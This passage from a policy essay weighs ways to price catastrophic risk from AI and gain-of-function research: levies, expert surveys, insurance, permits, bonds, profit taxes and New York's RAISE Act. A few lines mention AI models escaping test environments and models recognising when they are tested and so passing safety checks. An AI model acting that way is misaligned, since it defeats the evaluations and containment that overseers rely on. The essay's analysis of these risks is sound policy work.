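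Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, call the factor of 10 and the quarantine factor of 100 arbitrary. They calculate that vaccines and drugs together make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also point to three accidents involving the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff took dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless. The people who received it had none of the first laboratory's protections. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years also proves little, because that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 2,044, or 0.15 per cent.

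These objections are persuasive. Several of Fouchier's safeguards work only if somebody notices the exposure, so they would all fail if nobody did. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce the average chance of spread about ninefold, not a hundredfold. But rejecting his estimate still leaves the price uncertain. The highest charge calculated from Lipsitch and Inglesby's own figures is 800 times the lowest, mostly because nobody knew how deadly the altered virus would be in people.

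*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports two estimates from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that the US government commissioned to make an independent assessment. Gryphon put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such American research at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year, and estimated that an escaped natural flu strain would kill 4 million to 80 million people. With these estimates, the levy on the whole American programme would be between $720 million and $720 billion a year.

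### Adding the risk to the grant

*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposes including the expected damage in the cost of each research grant. Suppose two projects each need $1 million, and an independent assessor puts the expected damage at $3 million for one and $20,000 for the other. The scientists on the grant panel would then choose between a project costing $4 million and one costing $1.02 million. They would only have to decide whether the first project was worth nearly four times as much as the second, without weighing lives against knowledge themselves.

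The government would increase research budgets to cover the new charges, so science as a whole would not shrink. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that the public already bears the hidden cost of this risk, which in effect subsidises dangerous experiments relative to safe ones.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two ways to get the estimate. Under the first, the law would make laboratories liable for any accident, careless or not, and require them to insure against it. Insurers would have a reason to be accurate, because they would lose money if they underestimated the risk. But a pandemic could bankrupt the largest reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers). An insurer might also spend more on modelling the risk than it could earn in premiums, because so few laboratories do this work. The proposal would cap the liability and, if necessary, subsidise the modelling.

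Under the second option, the state would commission a body to estimate the risk, and laboratories would pay that amount to the agencies that would respond to a disaster. The charge could also cover theft and the misuse of published results, which courts would struggle to trace to a particular laboratory. However, the assessors would lose nothing by being wrong, and they might come under political pressure. Gryphon did not fully endorse its own figures for accidents and gave none for deliberate misuse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not choose between the two options, and *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) again presents both.

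In *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke goes further and suggests allowing risky pandemic research only if private insurers will cover it. Their refusal would then amount to a ban, even if they refused because the market was too small to bother with.

### How far apart the AI estimates are

Estimates of catastrophe from AI rest much more on judgment than those of the virus researchers, who had a record of laboratory infections to argue about. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers. Those asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad within 100 years gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent. Other researchers were asked questions with no time limit. Those asked about disasters from AI of any kind gave a median of 5 per cent, while those asked only about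 disasters caused by people losing control of AI gave a median of 10 per cent, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one.

Debate does not necessarily bring people's estimates closer together. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts who were worried about AI and forecasters who were sceptical. At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.1 per cent. By the end, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent. If these final risks are spread over the years to 2100 and applied to a $10 trillion loss, the worried group's estimate would justify a levy on the whole industry of about $29 billion a year, and the sceptics' about $160 million a year.

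Officials would have to combine the experts' estimates into one number. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The levies based on these estimates would be $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion. Officials could average the three by adding them and dividing by three (the arithmetic mean) or by multiplying them and taking the cube root (the geometric mean).

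| How officials pool the estimates | Levy | If the lowest estimate falls to 1 in a billion | If the highest estimate rises to 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $34 billion | $34 billion | $67 billion |
| Geometric mean | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Median | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |

The most worried expert's estimate accounts for 99 per cent of the arithmetic mean, so the other two have little effect on it. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because any one expert can lower it as far as he likes by giving a low enough figure, and a figure of zero would make the levy zero.

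The right way to combine the experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If each has a different theory of how AI will behave, and officials think the three theories are equally likely to be true, the expected loss is the arithmetic mean of the estimates. If the experts are all estimating the same thing with error, and are as likely to be a hundred times too high as a hundred times too low, the geometric mean is a better guess. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää et al., 2014) found that a method close to the geometric mean did better than simple averaging on questions about world events. Unlike estimates of AI risk, those forecasts could be checked against what happened.

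In Shavell's model, the best single tax is the average harm, which here would be $34 billion. But if the three theories are equally likely, there is a two-in-three chance that this levy is too high by a factor of at least 34. Officials could defend it as the best available choice and still expect it to close an industry that should have stayed open. The choice of experts matters as much as the formula. If nine out of ten experts said 1 in a million and the tenth said 1 in 100, the arithmetic mean would give a levy of $10 billion, almost all of it due to the tenth expert's estimate.

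### Losses with no upper limit

So far the loss has been a fixed $10 trillion. Suppose instead that there is a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss, a 1-in-20,000 chance of a $2 trillion loss, a 1-in-40,000 chance of a $4 trillion loss, and so on. Each possibility adds $100 million to the expected loss. If the list never ends, the expected loss is infinite and no levy is high enough. If each chance is a third of the one before, instead of half, the total is only $300 million. A century without a catastrophe would not show which list was right.

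The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) made a related argument about global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Scientists have limited data, so they are unsure how widely the possible outcomes are spread, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than if the spread were known. In Weitzman's model, each dollar lost also does more harm as people get poorer. As outcomes get worse, the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the amount society should pay to avoid the risk has no upper limit.

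Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that this result needs special assumptions. One is that people would give up almost everything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin, which they plainly don't do. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, pointed out that the amount worth paying is finite if there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be. With such a limit, the amount may even be larger when extreme outcomes are relatively rare, because moderate disasters count for more. Weitzman considered a limit too, but warned that the answer would depend heavily on where it was set.

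One possible limit on the losses is the death of everyone alive. At $9 million each, 8 billion deaths come to $72 quadrillion. If the losses in the example stop there, the levy is about $1.7 billion a year when the chance halves at each step and about $300 million when it falls to a third at each step. If the chance falls by only 30 per cent at each step, the levy is about $76 billion, mostly because of the five largest losses. The replies to Weitzman therefore show that a levy is still possible in principle, because the expected loss is finite, but they give officials little help in choosing between $300 million and $76 billion.

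### Trout's fee for each training run

Trout's preferred alternative to Weil's punitive damages is a fee charged under his proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers would have to join if they trained models above a threshold of "effective compute", the number of operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of current training methods. In return for the fees, the government would pay claims on their behalf for disasters too large to insure.

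A government agency would put a value on various kinds of disaster. Each year it would ask experts how likely each disaster was over a given period for models of different sizes, and use their answers to set the fees until the next survey. The agency would survey developers as well as independent specialists, because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. A developer that skipped a survey could not train a new frontier model until the next survey.

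Adjusting for efficiency would slow the decay that affects an ordinary compute levy, although officials would still have to estimate the adjustment. The fee would reward precaution only if the experts were asked about it. Trout's sample question specifies only the model's compute and the type of disaster, so a careful developer and a careless one would owe the same for runs of the same size. To charge them differently, the agency would have to ask experts about each developer's safeguards, which most of them would never have seen. Trout makes the same criticism of the indemnity fees the US government used to charge nuclear power stations. Officials multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed amount, so an operator could lower its fee only by building a smaller plant.

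Part of the revenue would pay for safety research. Any developer can use the results of such research, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Trout would therefore match developers' contributions through a method called quadratic financing, from Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2019) in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If one developer gives $9 million, the project receives $9 million and the government adds nothing. If nine developers give $1 million each, it receives

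(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $81 million

and the government pays $72 million of that. The formula favours research that many developers find useful. It also rewards a developer that secretly divides its $9 million among nine subsidiaries, so officials would have to check who was behind each contribution.

### Paying experts to be honest

Experts may not take a survey seriously, and developers have a reason to understate the danger. The government can't reward the answers that turn out to be right, because it may never find out which they were. Trout would use a scoring method that Prelec (2004) described in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the other respondents will choose each answer. Someone who chooses answer k receives

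score = log(xₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ ÷ xⱼ)

Here x is the share of people who gave a given answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is the respondent's own prediction. The first term is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and is at most zero. The government chooses α, a positive number, to set how much the predictions count.

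Suppose the agency asks 1,000 experts whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a particular disaster within ten years. Thirty per cent say yes, but the geometric mean of their predictions of how the group would answer is 15 per cent yes and 85 per cent no. With α equal to 1 and natural logarithms, three experts score as follows.

| Expert | Answer | Predicted share of yes | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
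|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 30% | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| B | Yes | 10% | 0.69 | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| C | No | 10% | −0.19 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

Experts answer before they know these scores. A worried expert has probably seen something worrying and will assume that some colleagues have seen it too. She therefore expects more people to say yes than the average respondent predicts, so she expects yes to score best. An unworried expert has a similar reason to say no. Prelec proved that each respondent does best by being honest if the others are honest, provided that there are enough respondents and that they start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned.

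The method does not guarantee that the answers are accurate, because the score depends only on what other people said. If a thousand virus researchers sincerely believed that quarantine made an outbreak a hundred times less likely, they would score well for saying so, even if it were false. An expert who had discovered a new danger on her own might score badly for reporting it. Even if the three experts who gave 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 were all honest, the levy would still be $1 billion or $34 billion, depending on how their answers were pooled.

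Developers are a harder case, because a developer might save far more by giving a low answer than it would earn from any reward for honesty. Trout suggests making the reward much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option removes the reason to understate the risk, but a developer could still gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. Trout would rely on independent experts outnumbering developers, and would fine anyone who colluded.

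Respondents also have to base their predictions on their own knowledge. Trout would bar them from polling other experts just before the official survey, but they could still read published surveys, like the one by Grace and colleagues, and predict similar results. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

### What nuclear insurers got right

An insurer loses money if it charges too little, so it has a reason to be careful without a special scoring method. The closest precedent for AI is nuclear power. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American utilities in the 1950s largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made operators buy cover, placed all the liability on them and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers pooled their funds in a single body, now called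 American Nuclear Insurers, which inspects each plant and adds surcharges where it finds weaknesses. The surcharges correlate with the government regulator's reports on the plants, so the insurers seem to have learned something about which plants were riskier.

Insurers also seem to have estimated the overall risk better than the government. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The government's Rasmussen Report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. But the 1981 study is weaker evidence of foresight if insurers had already raised their premiums in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

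The premiums covered only what insurers had agreed to pay. If a policy pays up to $500 million and the chance of an accident that exhausts it is 1 in 400 a year, the insurer expects to pay $1.25 million a year, whether the accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. Adjusted for inflation, American Nuclear Insurers' maximum payout has hardly grown since 1957. The government could combine the insurers' estimate of how often accidents happen with its own estimate of the damage, but the insurers would have no money at stake on the damage estimate.

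Nuclear insurance also reduced risk in ways that had little to do with price. One insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that the institute once got a company's two top executives dismissed by showing the board and the regulator warnings that the executives had ignored. An insurance requirement could therefore make AI companies more careful even if the premiums were poor estimates of the risk.

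In other fields, insurers have done better with dangers they had thought about than with those they had not. Life insurers plan for epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, but insurers of business interruption had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, so anyone estimating the risk from premiums would have put it close to zero.

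### What insurers would charge for AI

Trout expects insurers either to refuse to cover catastrophes from AI or to add so many exclusions that the cover is worth little. He says insurers are already removing AI from their ordinary policies and selling cover for it separately. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. An exclusion shows that an insurer does not want a risk at the usual premium, but does not put a price on that risk.

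From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few might cover an AI developer for catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year at that rate. Typical insurance against cyberattacks costs 0.05 to 0.5 per cent. Insurers usually aim to pay out only 40 to 60 per cent of what they collect, and they charge extra when they don't understand a risk, so a premium of 6 to 10 per cent does not imply an equal chance of disaster. A developer could not reduce the extra charge by being careful.

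Trout doubts that anyone would offer cover far above $500 million unless the government intervened. He wants to require the few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, including biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, for $2 billion or more each. A developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent. Trout hopes developers would instead set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did, and lend it engineers who understood the technology. If they refused, the government would threaten to make existing insurers form a pool and charge the developers more. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that might benefit from such a rule, though the company did not fund the research.

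Even a $2 billion policy would cover very little of the largest losses. If a $10 trillion accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, an insurer with a $2 billion limit expects to pay out $200,000 a year for it. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, 5,000 times as much. A developer that paid only the premium would therefore cover the smaller accidents but almost none of the danger that a levy is meant to address.

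Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, and that premiums will depend mostly on things like a company's size and what its customers use its products for. Such premiums can discourage a company from expanding but give it little reason to be careful. Insurers can also refuse cover to companies that lack certain protections, as they already do with businesses that let staff log in with only a password. This could make companies more careful without anyone having to estimate the probability of disaster, provided insurers know which protections work.

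When there are too few past losses to estimate the risk from, insurers can model how an accident would happen, as nuclear insurers do. Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation is a simple example. It was useful mainly because it showed that the two sides, who had the same records of infected workers, disagreed mostly about what would happen after an infection.

Reports of AI incidents could be used in the same way as those infection records. Suppose developers report 20 cases a year in which a model gets out of its test environment. If each case has a 1-in-100-million chance of growing into a $10 trillion disaster, the levy for the whole industry should be $2 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the levy should be $20 billion a year. More reports would improve the estimate of how often models get out, but would do little to improve the estimate of the chance of disaster until an incident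 came close to one.

The reports could still help to divide the levy among developers. If one developer has twice as many comparable incidents as another, it should pay about twice as much, whatever the total is. But a developer could then lower its bill by not reporting incidents, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against any charge that penalises laboratories for reporting accidents and near misses.

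## What can a regulator do when no measure is good enough?

Incident reports may help to divide a levy among AI developers, but they don't determine its total. Economists who study pollution have designed several instruments that work without an estimate of expected harm. Each still requires the state to measure something, such as the amount of an activity, the condition of a lake or a company's profits.

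### Choosing a target and adjusting the charge

William Baumol and Wallace Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, accepted that officials could rarely calculate the harm done by one more unit of pollution. They proposed that officials choose an acceptable level of pollution, charge every polluter the same rate per unit, and raise or lower the rate until total pollution reaches that level.

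Suppose two factories each emit 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the city wants to cut the total by 8 tonnes. At factory A, the cost of cutting the next tonne is $100 times the number of tonnes already cut. At factory B, it is $300 times that number. The city starts with a charge of $300 a tonne, so A cuts 3 tonnes and B cuts 1. The total cut is only 4 tonnes, so the city raises the charge to $600. A now cuts 6 tonnes and B cuts 2, at a combined cost of $2,400. Ordering each factory to cut 4 tonnes would have cost $3,200.

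The city found the right charge without knowing either factory's costs or how much harm sulphur dioxide does. But it had to measure emissions, and somebody had to choose the 8-tonne cut. Baumol and Oates admitted that the target was somewhat arbitrary. They showed only that a uniform charge reaches it at the lowest cost.

A government could apply the method to AI by setting a target for the total compute that developers use for training each year, then raising the rate per FLOP until they meet it. Compute would still be only a proxy for danger, and a fixed target would allow more capable models every year as training methods improved. Reducing compute also would not necessarily reduce danger by the same amount, because the developer that can most cheaply give up a training run may be the most careful one.

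Trial and error is harder to accept when mistakes are permanent. If the city's first charge is too low, residents breathe dirtier air for a few months, but too low a first charge on training may allow a developer to build the system that the target was meant to prevent. Training runs are also few, large and planned in advance, so officials might learn very little from each adjustment before the industry changes again.

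### When a limit is better than a price

The state can avoid these adjustments by limiting the activity directly. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the condition for choosing between a charge and a limit. If the state knew every firm's costs and benefits, the two could produce the same result. Without that knowledge, the state can't be sure how much activity will take place under a charge or how much a limit will cost.

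Suppose an industry does x units of training a year. The next unit is worth $(10 − x) billion on average, $2 billion more in a good year and $2 billion less in a bad one. Officials have to set the policy before they know which kind of year it will be. The next unit does $5 billion of expected harm when x is 5, so officials can either charge $5 billion a unit or limit the industry to 5 units. The industry does 7 units in a good year and 3 in a bad one under the charge, and 5 in both under the limit.

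The better policy depends on how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises as the industry does more.

| Rise in harm per extra unit, for each unit of training | Average loss with the charge | Average loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| $0.25 billion | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| $1 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $4 billion | 6.4 | 0.4 |

*Losses in billions of dollars a year, compared with the best amount of training in each kind of year.*

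Restated for a harmful activity, Weitzman's formula is

advantage of the charge = σ² × (b − h) ÷ 2b²

Here b is how steeply the value of another unit falls, h is how steeply the harm from another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the error about value. In the example, b is 1 and σ² is 4. The charge is better when b is larger than h, and the limit is better when h is larger. Uncertainty about the level of harm does not affect the choice if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about value.

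This seems to favour a limit for AI, because people who fear a catastrophe often think the danger rises steeply once systems pass some level of capability. But nobody knows where that level is, and that changes the answer. Suppose training is harmless up to some point and causes a $100 billion disaster beyond it.

- If officials know that the point lies somewhere between 4 and 7 units, they should set a limit of 4. The industry then does the best amount in both kinds of year. The best charge is $8 billion a unit, which keeps the industry at 4 units in a good year but stops all training in a bad one. The average loss is $12 billion.
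- If the point could lie anywhere between 0 and 20 units with equal probability, each extra unit adds a twentieth of the chance of disaster, or $5 billion of expected harm. Expected harm no longer rises steeply anywhere. A charge of $5 billion is then exactly right, while the best limit loses $2 billion on average.

A steep rise in danger is therefore a good reason for a limit only when officials know roughly where the rise begins. The size of the disaster can matter more than the choice of instrument. If the loss in the second case were $1 trillion, each unit of training would add $50 billion of expected harm, more than any unit is worth, so no training should take place.

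A regulator that doesn't know where the danger begins could set the limit at a level developers have already reached without a catastrophe. This works for a lake that has absorbed the same amount of phosphorus for years. It is less convincing for AI, because developers can change their methods and customers can find new uses for a model long after its release.

If the state sets a limit, it can let firms trade permits, so that those who value the activity most do it. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose such a market for AI computation, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They describe two common ways that existing carbon markets give permits away. "Grandfathering" gives each firm a fraction of what it used in the past, while "benchmarking" gives each firm an allowance for every unit of output, based on how efficiently good firms produce that output.

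Only grandfathering would suit a limit on catastrophic risk, because it fixes the total number of permits. If the allowance grows with output, a company that doubles its output doubles its permits, and the total has no fixed ceiling. However, grandfathering rewards the companies that trained the largest models before the rules began.

A limit on compute could encourage more efficient training, just as a levy could. Bornstein and Bedi describe how American export rules kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. One of them, DeepSeek, responded with more efficient methods and matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Bornstein and Bedi mean this as encouragement, and it is a good result for saving electricity, but it is also a warning for regulators. If efficiency triples in a year, officials have to cut the limit by two-thirds to keep the same models out of reach.

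### Charging everyone for the same outcome

Sometimes officials can see the total harm but not who caused it. Fertiliser from many farms may run into one lake, and testing the lake is much easier than watching every field. Kathleen Segerson (1988), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging each farm according to the condition of the lake:

charge on each farm = harm per kilogram × (total pollution − target)

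Suppose five farms drain into a lake, each kilogram of phosphorus does $10 of harm, and the target is 100 kilograms. If the lake receives 120 kilograms, every farm pays $200. If it receives 90, every farm gets $100. A farm that cuts its runoff by a kilogram is $10 better off, whatever the others do, and nobody has to know which farm made the cut. Segerson's version can also include a fixed penalty for exceeding the target.

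Each farm has to pay for the whole excess, because if the five shared the bill equally, a farm would save only $2 by preventing $10 of harm. The state therefore collects $1,000 for $200 of excess harm, which careful farmers are likely to think unfair. The charge also gives the farms a reason to act together, because cutting a kilogram saves them $50 as a group. They might then reduce pollution too much.

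A regulator might want to use this collective charge for AI when nobody can tell whose model helped with an attack. But a lake's condition changes every season, while there is no catastrophe to charge for until one happens. If a catastrophe caused $1 trillion of harm and there were ten developers worth $50 billion each, each would owe the full $1 trillion. The regulator would not have to trace the harm to a particular developer, but none of them could pay what they owed.

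Charging every developer for the full rise in losses could work better for smaller and more frequent harms, such as losses from cyberattacks that use AI. If those losses rose $3 billion above a baseline, each of the ten developers would pay $3 billion, regardless of its size. A developer that blocked $100 million of attacks would save $100 million without having to prove that it had blocked them. But its bill would also depend on how well hospitals and banks protected themselves, and on models released by companies that the state could not charge.

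American nuclear power has a partial version of Segerson's scheme. If an accident exhausts a plant's own insurance, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. This is far less than Segerson's formula would charge for a major accident, but it gives every operator a financial reason to care how the others behave. Their industry institute, which Trout credits with removing two executives, can influence that behavior. AI developers under a similar rule might share safety methods and press careless rivals to improve, but they would also have a shared interest in keeping incidents quiet.

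*Accidents Happen* (Sproul and Zilberman, 2011) examines accidents in which the state sees the outcome but not the precautions taken beforehand. In their model, firms can reduce the chance of an accident, reduce its severity, or clean up afterwards. Strict liability produces the right behaviour if firms can pay. For firms that cannot, the state could offer a subsidy. A third option is compulsory mutual insurance, which keeps the money within the industry, much as tradable permits do.

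The subsidy has to pay out in every period, even when there is no accident. For a rare catastrophe, the payments would be impractically large. Suppose a precaution reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $100 million to society. A developer that receives a bonus for each year without an accident will value the precaution at $100 million only if the bonus is $1 trillion. The pool costs taxpayers less, but it cannot pay out more than its members own.

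### A deposit against the worst case

*A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (Costanza and Perrings, 1990) proposes that anyone starting an activity with uncertain environmental effects first deposit an amount equal to the best current estimate of the largest possible damage. The deposit earns interest. The state returns part of it whenever the firm shows that the worst case is less damaging than estimated, and uses the rest to repair any damage. Mining companies already deposit money against the cost of restoring the land.

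A regulator using bonds needs an estimate of the worst loss but not of its probability. A bond also moves the burden of proof to the firm, which usually knows more about the activity than officials do. The firm has to show that the activity is safe to get its money back, whereas under a levy officials have to show that it is dangerous before they can charge much for it.

The obvious difficulty for AI is the size of the bond. A developer worth $50 billion cannot deposit $1 trillion, so the state would have to accept about $5 billion. If the developer raises money at 10 per cent and the deposit earns 4 per cent, the bond costs it $300 million a year. That may discourage training as much as a large levy would, and the requirement would exclude developers that could not raise $5 billion.

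The bond's effect on precaution depends on how the developer gets it back. Bornstein and Bedi suggest returning a deposit with interest after a set period if the model has caused no safety problems. They compare it with Michigan's bottle deposits, which brought back 95 per cent of bottles after a year. But a returned bottle proves that nobody threw it away, whereas two years without a safety problem are weak evidence that a model is safe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the developer will get its deposit back after two years 99.98 per cent of the time.

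The developer's incentive to be careful is correspondingly small. A precaution that halved the risk of a $1 trillion loss would reduce society's expected losses by $50 million a year, but would reduce the developer's expected losses from its $5 billion deposit by only $250,000 a year.

Returning the money on evidence of safety would be a much stronger incentive, because each year's delay costs the developer $300 million. The developer would spend heavily on whatever evidence officials accepted. If they accepted good results on a test that models can recognise, the bond would reward those results. If they accepted nothing, the bond would become a permanent charge that no precaution could reduce. Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy add in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993) that the state may be tempted to find fault to keep the money. An independent tribunal could decide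 when to release it, but would face the same scientific uncertainty.

### Economic models of AI with unknown harm

Two groups of economists have modelled the regulation of AI when its harm is uncertain. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology after a disaster. Firms decide when to adopt the new technology but do not bear all the damage it causes.

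Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should usually adopt a new technology slowly at first and faster later, as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe. They also find that faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the damage is large and rises in proportion to productivity, a technology that is improving quickly will soon be able to do much more harm, so learning about it first is more valuable.

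Without regulation, firms adopt a new technology too early. A single tax on all uses reduces this problem but generally cannot eliminate it, because the expected damage varies between sectors, as it does between Shavell's oil tankers. Setting a different tax for each sector would require an estimate of the harm in each one.

How much a regulator learns by waiting depends on how often a dangerous technology would cause a disaster. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 4 per cent. If a dangerous technology causes a disaster only once in 1,000 years, the same ten years reduce the chance from 10 to 9.9 per cent. In that case, a tax that fell as confidence in the technology's safety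 grew would either hardly fall or fall without good reason.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) focuses on what developers choose to build. In the paper's model, more novel algorithms may be more valuable, but their effects on other people are harder to predict. The regulator can require approval or testing before release, make developers liable, or do both.

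Approval and testing are not enough by themselves. A test can stop an algorithm whose harm exceeds its benefits, but an approved algorithm may still do some harm that its developer does not pay for, so the developer chooses one that is too novel. Liability corrects this choice if the developer can pay for the harm, but a developer with limited assets still takes too much risk. When testing is cheap, requiring both testing and liability comes close to the best result, even if developers cannot pay for the largest losses.

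The combination works because testing keeps the worst algorithms off the market, so developers can afford to pay for most of the remaining harm. It is attractive for ordinary AI products because it requires no advance estimate of the probability of harm. For catastrophic risk, it works only if the tests find the few systems that could do more damage than a developer could pay for. Models that can detect that they are being tested, or that have skills nobody has thought to look for, are the most likely to pass. Testing before release also does not prevent a model from causing harm inside the developer's own laboratory.

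### Fees that pay for supervision

A government can charge developers without claiming to know how much risk they pose. New York is about to do so under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework, file a disclosure statement and pay "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the Act.

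New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services runs the scheme, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the office has opened a registration portal. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the Act.

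If five developers repaid all of that in equal shares, each would owe about $2.1 million. That is 0.3 per cent of a $700 million training run, too little to change anyone's plans. The fee could still reduce risk by paying for inspectors. An agency that knows more about developers' safeguards could also help set better-informed charges later.

The Act does not specify what the shares should be proportional to, although it allows the office to make rules. Suppose only two companies qualified, one with revenue of $30 billion and the other with $1 billion. If the shares were equal, each company would pay $5.2 million. If they were proportional to revenue, the larger company would pay about $10.1 million and the smaller about $0.3 million. Neither formula requires anyone to measure risk.

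A court can annul a fee over such a detail, as happened in the European Union. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission charge very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Each platform's share depends on its average number of monthly users in the EU, and the fee cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them.

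The court found that the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions. Because the method was an essential part of the fee, the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court did not rule that the Commission had counted the users wrongly or that the platforms should pay nothing, and it left the decisions in effect for a limited time so that the Commission could correct the error.

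A disputed estimate of catastrophic risk will need even more legal care than a count of users. The European fee is also capped at a share of net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing, however much supervision it needs. An AI developer that spends more on training than it earns would be exempt under the same rule.

Oversight costs little compared with a levy on expected harm. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in 2026, of which up to $10 million was for the federal centre that tests AI models. A levy of $500 million on one training run would cover the $55 million nine times over. Faivre and Cen want a steady source of income for oversight, because annual budgets depend on changing political priorities. They warn that the money may go elsewhere unless the law reserves it for this purpose.

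### Taxing unusual profits

Faivre and Cen also consider taxing large developers' excess profits, those above some normal return. They argue that a few companies gain most from the largest models, whose harms may be too widespread to trace to one product. The tax authority would not have to measure compute or capability, and developers could not avoid the tax by keeping a model just below a size threshold. Faivre and Cen accept that the tax does not distinguish good uses from bad ones or put a price on any particular harm.

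A tax on excess profit can leave a company's choices unchanged. If the state takes half of all excess profit, the most profitable plan before the tax is still the most profitable after it, so a developer that would have skipped a $30 million safeguard will still skip it. The revenue might pay for inspectors or emergency planning, but the tax itself would not make the model safer.

A tax on profits could slow a race between developers if the losers get no tax relief. Suppose a company has a one-in-four chance of winning the race and making $40 billion, and will lose $8 billion otherwise. Its expected gain is $4 billion, so it enters. With a 50 per cent tax on the winner's profit and no relief for losers, it would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would stay out. The tax would discourage a careful company as much as a careless one, and might leave fewer but larger developers in the race.

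Excess profit is also difficult to measure when a company sells many things. Google's profits come mostly from advertising, so officials would have to decide which of them came from AI. Faivre and Cen mention separate reporting or a separate subsidiary as possible solutions. A company could then try to move profits to another part of the group, but it would have no reason to hide what its models can do.

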